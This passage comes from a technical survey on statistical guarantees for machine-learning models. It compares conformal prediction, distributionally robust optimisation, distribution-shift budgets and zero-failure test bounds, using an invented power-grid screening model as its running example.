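| DRO, larger radius | 96.5 | 63.1 | 95.5 | 2.38 | 100.0 | 26.9 |

The Bernstein row uses an inequality that accounts for $\delta$ and is tighter than Hoeffding's when $\delta$ is small. The DRO radii were 0.02 and 0.03 on ImageNet, 0.002 and 0.003 on MMLU, and 1 and 3 metres on nuScenes.

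Split conformal prediction kept an average of 90.1 percent of cases below the threshold in all three tasks, as guaranteed. But a developer with a single calibration sample would have missed the target almost half the time. The exact correction fixes this with little drawback. It targets exactly 90 percent, so its results of 89.1 and 89.0 percent are within the noise expected from 1,000 repetitions.

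The DRO rows show why a radius tuned on one task does not carry over to another. A radius of 0.02 was about right for ImageNet, but 0.003 was already too large for MMLU, where the scores cluster near 1. At that radius, the MMLU threshold rose above 1 in 16 percent of samples, and the set then contained all four options, which is valid but useless. On ImageNet the same thing happened in 6 percent of samples at the larger radius, and those samples raised the average set size from 3.0 labels to 63.1. The nuScenes scores are distances in metres, which have no such ceiling, so DRO was about as efficient there as conformal prediction. The conformal corrections, by contrast, were the same in all three tasks.

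Long and colleagues make clear that none of these DRO radii came from the formula. For scores ranging from 0 to 1, the certified radius at this sample size is at least 0.039, larger than every radius they tried on ImageNet and MMLU. The DRO percentages are therefore measurements on these data sets and do not test the guarantee.

They recommend conformal prediction by default when calibration and operation share the same distribution. They prefer DRO when the threshold must hold over a set of distributions, or when there are too few calibration cases for conformal prediction to give a finite threshold. They also suggest using the gap between the conformal threshold and the empirical quantile as a first guess for a DRO radius, but warn that a set of this size may not contain $P_0$. Both guarantees limit how often the score exceeds the threshold, but not the mean loss or how bad the cases that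 exceed it are.

### Learning the radius from forecast errors

Many decisions depend on a forecast that changes from day to day. Several papers from 2026 centre the ambiguity set on the forecast instead of past data and let the radius change with conditions.

Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trains one neural network to predict seven possible sets of next-day stock returns and their probabilities, and another to predict the radius of the ambiguity set. The second network learns from past forecast errors, measured as the scaled distance between the actual returns and the predicted mean. Its main training penalty is 0.9 for each unit by which the radius is below the error and 0.1 for each unit by which it is above. The expected penalty is lowest when the radius equals the 90th percentile of the errors, given the day's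 conditions.

At best, a radius like this covers a single outcome rather than the true distribution. If the forecast distribution were exactly right, a set of radius zero would contain the true distribution, even though individual days would still differ from the predicted mean. Conversely, rare but very large errors beyond the 90th percentile can put the true distribution farther from the forecast than this radius.

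Even the coverage of single outcomes fell short. On 515 test days for a portfolio of 20 US stocks, the radius covered 75.5 percent of the errors instead of 90, missing about 126 days instead of the expected 52. Guo attributes the shortfall to selecting the settings for good decisions and to a penalty on large radii. Coverage was 75.3 percent without the penalty and 75.0 percent without the final round of training for decision quality, so neither explains much of the shortfall. The remaining explanations are the selection of settings or a change in the market between the training and test periods.

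The learned radius did not improve returns either. With the same forecasts, a single fixed radius chosen on validation data earned 27.5 percent a year, compared with 26.3 percent for the learned one. The learned radius was smaller on average (24.3 compared with 35.4), and its worst losses were very slightly lower. Guo suggests adjusting the radius by split conformal prediction when strict coverage matters. This would restore 90 percent coverage for single outcomes under the usual assumption that the days are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

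### Conformal radii around a predicted centre

A second paper, *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026), seeks a set that contains the true distribution $P_0$ itself. Guo proves that the worst-case loss is a valid bound wherever the set is centred, as long as the set contains $P_0$ with the stated probability. The argument is the same as for a set centred on the data.

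A good forecast allows a smaller radius only if it is closer to $P_0$ than the data are. If it is always closer, the radius needed around it for a given confidence is never larger than the radius needed around the data. If it is closer in only 90 percent of samples, Guo's result guarantees only that a radius giving 95 percent confidence around the data gives at least 85 percent around the forecast.

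Guo calibrates such a radius with split conformal prediction, which Long and colleagues describe as working across different problem instances. Each calibration case is a whole problem with its own data and true distribution. In outline, the developer measures how far the true distribution was from the predicted centre in each past problem, ranks the distances, and takes a high one as the radius. The guarantee covers the true distribution of a new problem of the same kind, but only on average over problems and calibration samples.

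With real data, the developer has only a sample from each past problem, not the true distribution that a simulation provides, so sampling error affects every measured distance. A grid operator also has only one grid, not hundreds of comparable ones. Treating each past month as a separate problem would require the months to be exchangeable, which seasons and growing demand rule out. Guo warns of the same difficulty with financial data, where splitting a time series at random leaks information from the future and invalidates the stated guarantee.

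Guo tested the approach on inventory problems, simulated portfolios, distribution shifts and real financial data. Calibration was reliable in controlled settings but had "no uniform radius-efficiency or decision-value advantage". Conformal calibration can therefore make coverage more trustworthy without making the set smaller or the decision better.

### Correcting the forecast before setting the radius

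If a forecast is systematically wrong, the radius has to be at least as large as the error, however much data the developer collects. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reduce that error first. For each calibration case, they find the forecast percentile at which the actual outcome fell. If the forecast is correct, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If 20 percent of outcomes fall above the 90th percentile, the forecast understates high values, so the method stretches the forecast's upper part. The correction also changes the distance measure that defines the ambiguity set.

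For an outcome with a range of width $B$, their radius is

$$r=B\left[e_N+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\eta)}{2M}}\,\right],$$

where $M$ is the number of scenarios drawn from the forecast, and $e_N$ is a limit on the error of the estimated correction that holds with probability $1-\eta/2$. With this radius, the set contains the true distribution of the outcome under the current conditions with confidence $1-\eta$. This is a stronger claim than coverage on average over problems. The developer can make the second term small by drawing more scenarios, but reducing the first takes more calibration data.

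Finding $e_N$ is difficult. Zhou and colleagues give one explicit construction, which uses only calibration cases from similar conditions. With 300 such cases at 95 percent confidence, sampling error alone contributes 8.5 percent of the outcome's range. The developer must also supply a limit on how quickly the correct percentiles change with conditions. Like the density bound in the comparison by Long and colleagues, this limit cannot be learned from the data.

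For other estimators, Zhou and colleagues offer a bootstrap estimate. The developer redraws the calibration cases, refits the correction, and records the largest difference from the original curve. After many repetitions, the developer uses a high percentile of these differences as an estimate of the sampling part of $e_N$. To allow for bias, the developer adds the amount the curve changes when the smoothing width is halved. Zhou and colleagues call the result a practical proxy, because neither part is a proven limit for an arbitrary estimator.

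Their simulations use neither version. They select the radius from a grid, as follows:

1. Divide 500 validation outcomes into 50 batches of 10.
2. Starting with the smallest radius, compute the robust decision and its worst-case loss.
3. Count the batches whose average loss is no higher than that figure.
4. Stop at the first radius that covers at least 45 of the 50 batches. If none does, keep doubling the largest radius until one succeeds.

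With this radius, the method generally made better decisions than sets around the uncorrected forecast, especially when the forecasting model had the wrong shape and retraining could not fix it. But 45 successes in 50 are weak evidence of a 90 percent rate. A radius with a true rate of 85 percent would pass this test 22 percent of the time, and the search tests several radii, which makes a false pass more likely. Even for a single radius fixed in advance, it would take 49 successes in 50 to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at least 90 percent. Zhou and colleagues do check the coverage afterwards on another 500 outcomes that were not used to select the radius.

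The rate also refers to finite batches. Zhou and colleagues state that covering a batch's average loss, covering the true mean loss and containing the true distribution are three different things. The difference is decisive for rare failures. If a model fails once in 1,000 cases, 99 percent of batches of 10 contain no failure. A computed limit of zero on the failure probability would then cover 99 percent of the batches and pass easily, even though the true probability is 1 in 1,000.

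## What if conditions change after deployment?

The guarantees so far assume that the data come from the distribution the system will encounter in operation. A grid operator cannot count on this, because demand grows, new solar plants and batteries connect, and next summer may bring a hotter day than any on record. From here on, $P_0$ is the distribution that produced the data and $Q$ is the one encountered in operation.

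### Sampling error and the shift budget

To protect against $Q$, a Wasserstein set around the data must contain it. Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

$$W(Q,\hat P_N)\le W(P_0,\hat P_N)+W(Q,P_0).$$

The distance between $P_0$ and the data is sampling error. It shrinks as data accumulate, and the formulas of the earlier sections limit it at a stated confidence. The distance between $Q$ and $P_0$ is distribution shift, and it does not depend on $N$ at all. A radius that allows for both is

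$$r=r_N(\eta)+b,$$

where $b$ is the shift budget. If the shift is no larger than $b$, the set contains $Q$ with confidence $1-\eta$. The confidence level covers only the sampling part, because the limit on the shift is an assumption.

Long and colleagues derive the same split for the thresholds in the last section. If no score moves by more than $b$ between calibration and operation, adding $b$ to either the conformal or the DRO threshold preserves its guarantee. KL and chi-square divergences do not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a developer who uses them cannot simply add two radii.

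A radius computed from $N$ alone does not account for distribution shift. Suppose the losses of the invented grid model average 0.05 under $P_0$ but 0.07 in operation. With 3,000 test points, the one-dimensional radius is 0.025 and the upper limit on the average is about 0.075. This limit happens to hold because sampling error left enough of the radius to cover the shift. With 300,000 points, the radius falls to 0.0025 and the limit to about 0.0525, which is too low because the extra data only made the estimate of the average under $P_0$ more precise.

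In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) write that most published bounds require the radius to shrink to zero as data accumulate, which makes DRO more a tool against overfitting than against shift. They instead bound the gap between a trained model's loss under $Q$ and the best possible loss under $Q$. If the loss rises by at most $L$ per unit of distance, their bound for ordinary training includes $L$ times the whole shift, while their bound for DRO includes $L$ times only the part of the shift beyond the radius, plus a penalty that grows with the radius. With $L=2$, a shift of 0.05 and a radius of 0.02, DRO reduces the shift term from 0.10 to 0.06. Choosing the radius well therefore requires some knowledge of the shift. Li and colleagues note that without any such knowledge, reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally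 impossible.

### The simplest bound

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Failure is an event, so if the total variation between $P_0$ and $Q$ is at most $b$,

$$Q(\text{failure})\le P_0(\text{failure})+b .$$

Nobody can improve on this knowing only $b$, because the whole shift may turn safe cases into failures. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* by Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) gives a general formula in which the worst-case loss over a total-variation set is $1-b$ times the average loss over the worst fraction $1-b$ of cases, plus $b$ times the highest possible loss. With a loss of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this also equals the failure probability plus $b$.

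The grid operator wants a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. Suppose testing had established a probability of exactly 0.0005 under $P_0$. That leaves a margin of 0.0005, or about four hours a year. If the grid spends five hours a year in a new state in which the model always fails, the failure probability exceeds the operator's limit.

Ordinary samples cannot confirm that a shift is this small. If a new hazardous state makes up 0.0005 of operation, a sample of 3,000 operating points has a 22 percent chance of containing no case of it. Comparing whole distributions is harder still. With 100 equally likely categories, two samples of 3,000 points from the same distribution differ by a total variation of about 0.10 on average. Reducing this noise to 0.0005 would take about 126 million points in each sample. For continuous measurements, two samples normally share no values, so their total variation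 is 1 even when the distribution has not changed. An operator with enough labelled operating data to check the budget would do better to use it to measure the failure rate directly.

Total variation also counts harmless changes. If winter evenings rise from 10 to 11 percent of cases, the total variation is 0.01, twenty times the remaining budget. But if the model fails in 1 in 500 winter-evening cases and 1 in 3,000 other cases, this change raises its failure probability only from 0.0005 to about 0.00052. The kind of change the operator assumes therefore matters as much as the amount. The table shows how high a failure probability of 0.0005 can rise under different assumptions.

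| Assumption about the change | Highest failure probability in operation |
|---|---|
| Total variation of at most 0.01 | 0.0105 |
| 1 percent of cases come from an unknown source | 0.0105 |
| Cases move by at most 0.01 units on average, and every safe case is at least 1.5 units from failure | 0.0072 |
| KL divergence of at most 0.01 | 0.0062 |
| No kind of case becomes more than twice as common | 0.0010 |
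| Winter evenings rise from 10 to 11 percent, and nothing else changes | 0.0005 |

Assuming a limit on how much more common any kind of case can become just preserves the 1 in 1,000 figure. But this assumption excludes every case that could not have occurred under $P_0$, such as a fault in equipment that did not exist when the operator collected the data.

### Ways to set the budget

An operator can measure the distance between each past year and the next, and use the largest distance as the size of the ambiguity set. This takes many years of records, with enough data in each year that sampling error is small relative to the distance. In practice, that means comparing the model's losses, which are single numbers, instead of whole operating points. If the yearly changes are exchangeable, the next one has at most a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the largest of ten past changes. Reaching 95 percent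 confidence takes 19 changes, or twenty years of data, and the grid of twenty years ago may be very different from today's.

Chen and colleagues used a version of this with places instead of years. They trained models of California house prices on the eastern half of the data, tuned the robustness settings by holding out geographic blocks within that half, and tested on the westernmost 20 percent. Their method averaged an error of about \$107,000, compared with \$123,000 for Wasserstein DRO and \$127,000 for ordinary training. So tuning on differences between known places can help in a new one. But the test measured accuracy, not whether the chosen setting was large enough to cover the move from east to west.

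**Stresses that experts define.** Engineers can list conditions that the data lack, such as a heatwave with two lines out of service, and run the model on them in a simulator. This needs few records, but the simulator must be accurate under extreme conditions. The list also doesn't include probabilities, but setting a budget requires a limit on how often untested conditions occur. If engineers can only say that they occur in at most 1 of 200 hours, the total-variation budget is 0.005 and the bound cannot be better than 1 in 200. The obvious risk is that engineers leave a stress off the list.

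**Contamination models.** Here the operating distribution is a mixture,

$$Q=(1-\epsilon)P_0+\epsilon R,$$

in which $R$ can be anything. Peter Huber introduced this model into robust statistics in 1964. In the theory of imprecise probability, such a set of plausible distributions is a credal set, and one can read $\epsilon$ as the probability that the source of information is unreliable. The worst-case loss is $1-\epsilon$ times the ordinary average plus $\epsilon$ times the highest possible loss. For the grid model, an $\epsilon$ of 1 percent raises the average loss from 0.05 to about 0.06.

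If the loss has no upper limit, this worst case is infinite. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using the data to learn a "bulk" region that contains most of the probability, and letting the contamination act only inside it. Their method certifies the region with the one-dimensional inequality used earlier for the losses, so with 3,000 points at 95 percent confidence, it can't certify that the region leaves out less than 2.5 percent of the probability, which is 25 times the operator's target. A separate term limits the loss outside the region and depends on how heavy the tail is in operation.

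Chen and colleagues note that training data alone cannot reveal the true $\epsilon$, so they tune it by validation. Their certificate also contains other quantities that a developer generally cannot observe before deployment, including the share of the contamination that falls inside the region. When these quantities are unknown, they describe the certificate as a decomposition of the risk. In a simulated ordering problem with demand surges in 10 or 20 percent of test cases, their method gave the best trade-off between average cost and its variance. Without surges, a large $\epsilon$ made the method too cautious.

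The **Lévy-Prokhorov model** allows every case to move by up to a distance $a$, and a share $b$ of the probability to move anywhere. It suits a grid in which all the sensors drift slightly and a few fail. For conformal prediction, Long and colleagues add $b$ to the quantile level of the Hoeffding version and then add $a$ to the threshold. In the grid example, setting $b$ to 0.01 moves the threshold from the 82nd highest loss to the 52nd, before $a$ is added. The method requires $b$ to be smaller than $\delta$, the allowed rate of scores above the threshold, so at a target of 1 in 1,000 the operator must again establish a difference of less than 0.001.

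Long and colleagues tested such budgets on ImageNet photographs to which other researchers had added noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity. They calibrated on clean images and tested on corrupted ones, with the same 90 percent targets as before. With noise, the share of cases below split conformal prediction's threshold fell from 87 percent at the mildest level to 50 percent at the most severe. The Lévy-Prokhorov version, with $a=0.002$ and $b=0.02$, kept its guarantee for all three corruptions at the two mildest levels but lost it at higher levels. At the mildest level of blur, it met the target in every trial, with a median of 6.8 plausible labels out of 1,000.

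This is how a shift budget should behave, but Long and colleagues chose $a$ and $b$ using results on mildly corrupted images. A developer has no such results before deployment. Long and colleagues say the budget can come from prior knowledge or extra validation data, or a developer can vary it to study the trade-off between validity and caution.

Changes can also enter through the training data, for example from a faulty meter. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, study data in which an adversary has altered a fraction $\epsilon$ of the points arbitrarily and moved the rest by $\rho$ on average. Their bound on the error in estimating a mean has terms of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\rho$ that do not shrink as more data arrives, and they prove that no method can do better in large samples. Corrupting 1 percent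 of the points can thus leave an error of around a tenth of a standard deviation. An ambiguity set centred on such data may therefore need a separate allowance for error in its centre.

### Fixing the loss instead of the shift

Few people have a feel for the size of a KL divergence, but an engineer can often say how much loss is tolerable. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, therefore start from the loss. The developer sets the highest acceptable average loss $y$ and computes the smallest KL shift that would raise the average to $y$. They call this quantity the stability of the system. Duality again reduces the calculation to a search over one number:

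$$I_y=\max_{\lambda}\Big\{\lambda y-\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_i e^{\lambda\ell_i}\Big)\Big\}.$$

The smallest shift that raises the loss to $y$ weights each case in proportion to $e^{\lambda\ell_i}$, as does the worst distribution in a KL set. Stability is the largest KL radius at which the worst-case loss stays within $y$. DRO users calculate the worst-case loss at a chosen radius, and stability users use the same curve of worst-case loss against radius to find the radius for a chosen loss.

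Their main experiment compared three ways of scheduling jobs in a simulated queue. A neural network trained for the task had the lowest average cost, 1,869, compared with 1,904 for a simple rule that weighs the cost of delay against the speed of service, and 2,337 for serving jobs in order of arrival. With the acceptable cost set at about twice the network's average, stability was 0.225 for the network, 0.236 for the simple rule and 0.108 for serving in order of arrival. The simple rule's small advantage over the network grew as the acceptable cost rose. The researchers then simulated five changes, including a sudden rise in arrivals and a gradual slowing of service, and the simple rule held up better than the network. In this case, the stability measure identified the sturdier design from data collected under normal conditions, without anyone having to choose a radius.

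It is harder to judge a model's robustness in absolute terms than to rank models by it. If losses follow an exponential distribution, doubling their average takes a KL shift of 0.31, but doubling a failure probability of 0.0005 takes only 0.0002. The harmless rise in the share of winter evenings from 10 to 11 percent is more than twice that, at 0.0005. From the 0.0002 alone, an operator could not tell whether the model was fragile or the damaging shift was implausible. Namkoong and colleagues narrow the question by letting only chosen variables shift. In a study of US health surveys, they let a few core variables shift, such as employment and health status, and kept the distribution of everything else fixed given those variables.

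Stability is also hard to estimate when the threshold $y$ is high. The formula gives infinity if $y$ is above the largest observed loss, so a model with no failures in testing would appear perfectly stable. Namkoong and colleagues prove that, for losses with long tails, estimates converge more slowly as the threshold rises, and that no estimator can avoid this.

Robust satisficing applies a similar idea to training. The developer chooses a target loss $\tau$ somewhat above the lowest achievable average, and training looks for the model with the smallest number $k$ such that, for every distribution $P$,

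$$\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta,Z)]\le\tau+k\,W(P,\hat P_N).$$

*Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) explains that the average loss under a distribution $Q$ may exceed the target by at most $k$ times the distance between $Q$ and the data. Li and colleagues call $k$ the fragility. The bound holds for every $Q$, so there is no radius to choose. With a target of 0.06 and a fragility of 2, for example, the average loss is at most 0.10 as long as $Q$ is within 0.02 of the data.

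Anyone who wants to claim 0.10 must still argue that $Q$ is that close. Instead of the developer choosing a radius before training, whoever judges the result now has to choose it. Several findings support this reading. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that one can rewrite classical robust problems in this framework as a search for the largest uncertainty set that meets a given target. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, for convex problems, Wasserstein DRO and satisficing have the same family of solutions, so they give the same decision for suitable $\tau$ and $r$. Developers may also tune $\tau$ as they would a radius. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites studies in which satisficing generally beat robust optimization, but those studies used cross-validation to set both the target and the size of the uncertainty set.

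The two methods behave differently when someone misjudges the shift. In the experiments in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023), DRO could do better when the estimated range of shift was right, but satisficing was safer when the estimate was wrong. Li and colleagues reach a compatible theoretical result, in which DRO has the advantage when the size of the shift is known but not its direction, and satisficing can have the advantage when the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated. The second situation is common in infrastructure, where planners often know that demand will rise but not by how much.

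Moving the judgement can still be an improvement. Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer, where the link became credible because only an implausibly strong hidden cause could have explained it away. A judge could compare a grid model's stability with the shifts between past years, measured in the same units. But this requires the same records as setting a shift budget, and it has the same weakness if next year is unlike any before.

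### Data correlated in time

The sampling part of the radius assumes independent data, but consecutive hours on a grid are not independent. One remedy is to treat a longer stretch of time as a single data point. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) does this to estimate which states a system can reach over a fixed period. Each sample is a whole trajectory, so the states within it may depend on one another in any way, but different trajectories must be independent.

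If the grid operator counts each day as one sample, 3,000 consecutive hours give 125 samples, and Hoeffding's margin on the average loss grows from 0.022 to 0.11. Even this margin is optimistic, because a heatwave lasts longer than a day, so consecutive days are not independent. Week-long blocks would leave only 17 complete samples.

Pantazis and Chong also allow for shift by enlarging the estimated sets so that a trajectory moved by up to $R$ should still stay inside. A trajectory must then move farther than $R$ to escape, so a Wasserstein shift of $b$ can add at most $b/R$ to the probability of escape. In a simulation with 1,000 trajectories and a shift of at most 0.0243, the observed escape rates stayed below the resulting bound. But keeping $b/R$ to 0.0005 would require an $R$ of about 49 units. Most of the system's starting states lie within one unit of zero, so sets that large would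 be useless to an operator.

### Operators and attackers who respond to the model

Deploying a model can change the conditions it operates in. If the screening model seems reliable, operators may run the grid closer to its limits, and engineers may stop examining the points it clears. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. The operating distribution then depends on which model is in use, so distances between past years do not measure the relevant shift, because those years were all recorded before the model existed. A trial on part of the grid, with people still checking every decision, would provide some data on this shift. However, those data would describe behaviour under supervision, and retraining the model may change behaviour again.

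An attacker responds deliberately, so future attacks may exceed the $R$ that Pantazis and Chong describe as either the designer's choice or an estimate from observed attacks. The budget has a firmer basis if it follows from what an attacker can physically do, such as which meters they can reach and how much they can falsify a reading before other checks reject it. If an attacker can control a share $b$ of the inputs and make the model fail on all of them, the failure probability rises by almost $b$.

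Even a correct budget of this kind limits only an average. A model that fails on 0.0005 of operating points can fail every time against an attacker who can steer the grid to one of those points. The operator then has to show that the attacker can't reach any failing point. That is a robust optimization problem, and a sample of ordinary operating points provides little evidence about it.

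## What can be certified when few or no failures have been seen?

Assume that the invented grid model meets the same conditions in operation as in testing, and that its 3,000 test points are independent. None of them produced a failure, and the operator wants to know how high the failure probability could still be. Elementary statistics answers this without an ambiguity set. If the true failure probability is $p$, one test passes with probability $1-p$ and all $N$ tests pass with probability $(1-p)^N$. The operator rules out every $p$ that would make a clean record less likely than $\eta$, which is 0.05 at 95 percent confidence. The largest value left satisfies

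$$(1-p)^N=\eta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-\eta^{1/N}.$$

This zero-failure bound is 0.000998 for 3,000 tests without a failure, just below the operator's target of 1 in 1,000. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, the bound is close to $3/N$, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

Lowering the limit on the failure rate by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many failure-free tests. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials as enough for limits of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001. The operator's stricter target of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials, or 34 years at one operating point an hour. Small tests support only loose limits. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an AI evaluation that found no false admissions among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9 percent on the false-admission rate. That result passed because the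 evaluators had set a tolerance of 20 percent beforehand.

The bound covers all kinds of failure together, because a failure of any kind would have been counted. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) sets out the conditions for such a bound for a detector of machine-written text. The tester must fix the number of tests in advance, use data that was not used to fit the model, and switch to a sequential method if the decision to stop testing depends on the results.

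Suppose an operator wants to show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 cases. The operator passes the model if it has no failures in 3,000 tests, and otherwise continues to 4,742 tests and passes it if it has failed only once. Each rule alone has a 5 percent chance of passing a model whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but using both raises that chance to 7.6 percent. Retraining after every failed test and starting again is worse. If every version has a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, at least one of the first fourteen will probably pass 3,000 tests without a failure.

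### When a few tests fail

With $k$ failures in $N$ tests, the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) upper limit is the failure probability $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have probability $\eta$. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies trained by reinforcement learning, computes this limit as the $1-\eta$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $N-k$. The table gives limits at 95 percent confidence.

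| Failures | Upper limit after 3,000 tests | Tests needed for 1 in 1,000 | Tests needed for 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00100 | 2,995 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 0.00158 | 4,742 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 0.00210 | 6,294 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 0.00350 | 10,511 | 1,051,000 |

With one failure in 3,000 tests, the large-sample rule from the section on smaller sets gave a limit of 0.00088 on the failure rate, but the exact limit is nearly twice as high.

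Requiring zero failures rejects many good models. A model that fails once in 3,000 cases fails a third as often as the target allows, but it has only a 37 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. To pass 95 percent of the time, a model would have to fail no more than once in about 58,000 cases. If the operator instead plans 10,511 tests and accepts up to five failures, the model that fails once in 3,000 cases passes 86 percent of the time, with the same confidence in the claim.

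An upper limit on the failure rate does not show how strongly a clean record favours a safe model over a slightly worse one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this by comparing how likely the record is under two failure rates. A record of 3,000 clean tests is about 4.5 times as likely if the model fails once in 2,000 cases as if it fails once in 1,000. For rates of 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 100,000, the ratio is only 1.015. When failure rates are this low, a single failure can be far more informative than a clean record. For AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, Kaur calculates that one harmful answer outweighs a clean result once the higher of the two rates is below about 1 in 750.

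### Ambiguity sets with no failure in the data

The result obtained from a divergence set depends on how the divergence treats outcomes that are absent from the data. Most divergences have the form $\sum_i \hat p_i\,\phi(p_i/\hat p_i)$, where $\hat p_i$ is the probability of an outcome in the data, $p_i$ is its probability under the candidate distribution, and $\phi$ is a convex function. If an outcome has probability zero in the data and probability $a$ under the candidate, its term in the sum needs a special rule. *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (Caunhye and Alem, 2021) states the usual rule, which sets the term to $a$ times the limit of $\phi(z)/z$ as $z$ goes to infinity.

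The limit is infinite for the chi-square divergence, where $\phi(z)=(z-1)^2$, and for the KL divergence measured from candidate to data, where $\phi(z)=z\ln z$, so both sets give zero risk at any radius. The standard maximum likelihood estimate is also zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a warning by Quigley and Revie that such an estimate is inadequate for risk-averse decisions.

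For the KL divergence measured from data to candidate, $\phi(z)=-\ln z$ and the limit is zero. The new outcome itself adds nothing to the divergence, which depends only on how much probability the observed outcomes lose. If the candidate gives failure a probability of $p$, the observed points share the remaining $1-p$. The divergence is smallest when they share it equally, so that each has $(1-p)/N$:

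$$D(\hat P_N\,\|\,P)=\sum_{i=1}^N\frac1N\ln\frac{1/N}{(1-p)/N}=-\ln(1-p).$$

A set of radius $r$ therefore allows every $p$ up to $1-e^{-r}$. With $r=\ln(1/\eta)/N$, this becomes

$$p\le 1-e^{-\ln(1/\eta)/N}=1-\eta^{1/N},$$

which is exactly the zero-failure bound. The match follows from the meaning of the divergence here, because $e^{-ND}$ equals $(1-p)^N$, the probability of a clean record. At this radius the set keeps precisely those failure probabilities that the test has not ruled out. The match ends with the first failure. With one failure in 3,000 tests, the same radius gives a valid but looser limit of 0.0019, compared with the exact 0.0016.

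However, the reversed KL set can't guide training. Any model that has no observed failures but could fail on some possible case gets the same worst-case failure probability, no matter how close it came to failing.

A Wasserstein set accounts for how close the system came to failing. The worst test loss was 0.5 and failure begins at 0.9, so probability has to move at least 0.4 to reach failure. With the one-dimensional radius of 0.025 from earlier, the failure probability can be at most 0.025/0.4, or about 6 percent. This bound is about 60 times weaker than the one from the direct test. Part of the difference arises because the inequality that supplied the radius limits the error at every loss level at once, and applied directly it limits the failure probability to 2.5 percent. The rest comes from converting the inequality into a Wasserstein radius. Certifying a failure probability of at most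 1 in 1,000 with a Wasserstein set would take a radius of 0.0004 and about 11.5 million tests.

The direct test gives the same upper limit on the probability of a loss above 0.5 as on the probability of a loss above 0.9. By the classical theory of tolerance limits, which Long and colleagues relate to conformal prediction, 3,000 independent losses show with 95 percent confidence that a loss above the highest observed value has a probability of at most 0.000998. Getting a lower figure for 0.9 requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

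Wasserstein sets have a better record in choosing designs that withstand unseen failures. Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim (2021), in *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties*, study networks whose nodes and lines may fail. A network with $n$ such parts has $2^n$ possible failure states, most of which never appear in the data. In their small example, the designer chooses line capacities for a network with three unreliable nodes and faces a large penalty for any shortfall in supply. Designs based on the average over the data needed at least 1,000 observations to come within 5 percent of the best possible cost. Designs based on a Wasserstein set of radius 0.001 did much better and varied less from sample to sample.

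The distance in that example is the number of nodes whose states differ. If the records contain no failures, a radius of 0.001 allows a probability of up to 0.001 that one node fails, or up to 0.0005 that two fail together, so choosing this radius means making an assumption about failure rates. Subramanyam and colleagues also give a formula for a radius that guarantees coverage. For three nodes and 1,000 observations at 95 percent confidence, it gives 0.51, about 500 times the radius they used. For ten nodes and 3,000 observations, it gives 11.7. Two ten-node states can be at most 10 apart, so a set with that radius contains every distribution.

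The results also depend on the distance used to define the Wasserstein set. If every pair of different states is one unit apart, the worst distribution in the set moves probability only to the worst state, a complete network failure. In the example, this set did no better than plain averaging at any radius. With this distance, the Wasserstein set is a total-variation set, which can give probability to unseen outcomes. The claim by Subramanyam and colleagues that divergence sets exclude such outcomes is therefore too broad, though it holds for chi-square and for the usual KL direction.

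Caunhye and Alem set separate probability limits for rare events, based on the Poisson distribution. On Brazilian flood and landslide data, this produced better relief plans than standard robust methods. But the method requires at least one rare event in the record, so an operator whose record has none cannot use it.

### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot establish the low failure rates required of the most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a typical target for aircraft control, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this target fails about once every 10 billion hours, so even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. By the rule of three, showing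 with 95 percent confidence that the software meets the target would require about three times as long without a failure.

Developers could also try to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, removing six faults reduced the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 removals, but finding the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years. The most frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free operation before the repair is weaker evidence about the repaired program.

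Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the aircraft target would take 1.3 years to test. The grid model may qualify. At one operating point an hour, 300,000 points represent 34 years of operation, but at a tenth of a second each they take just over eight hours to test. It is harder to obtain 300,000 points that are representative of operation, along with the correct answer for each.

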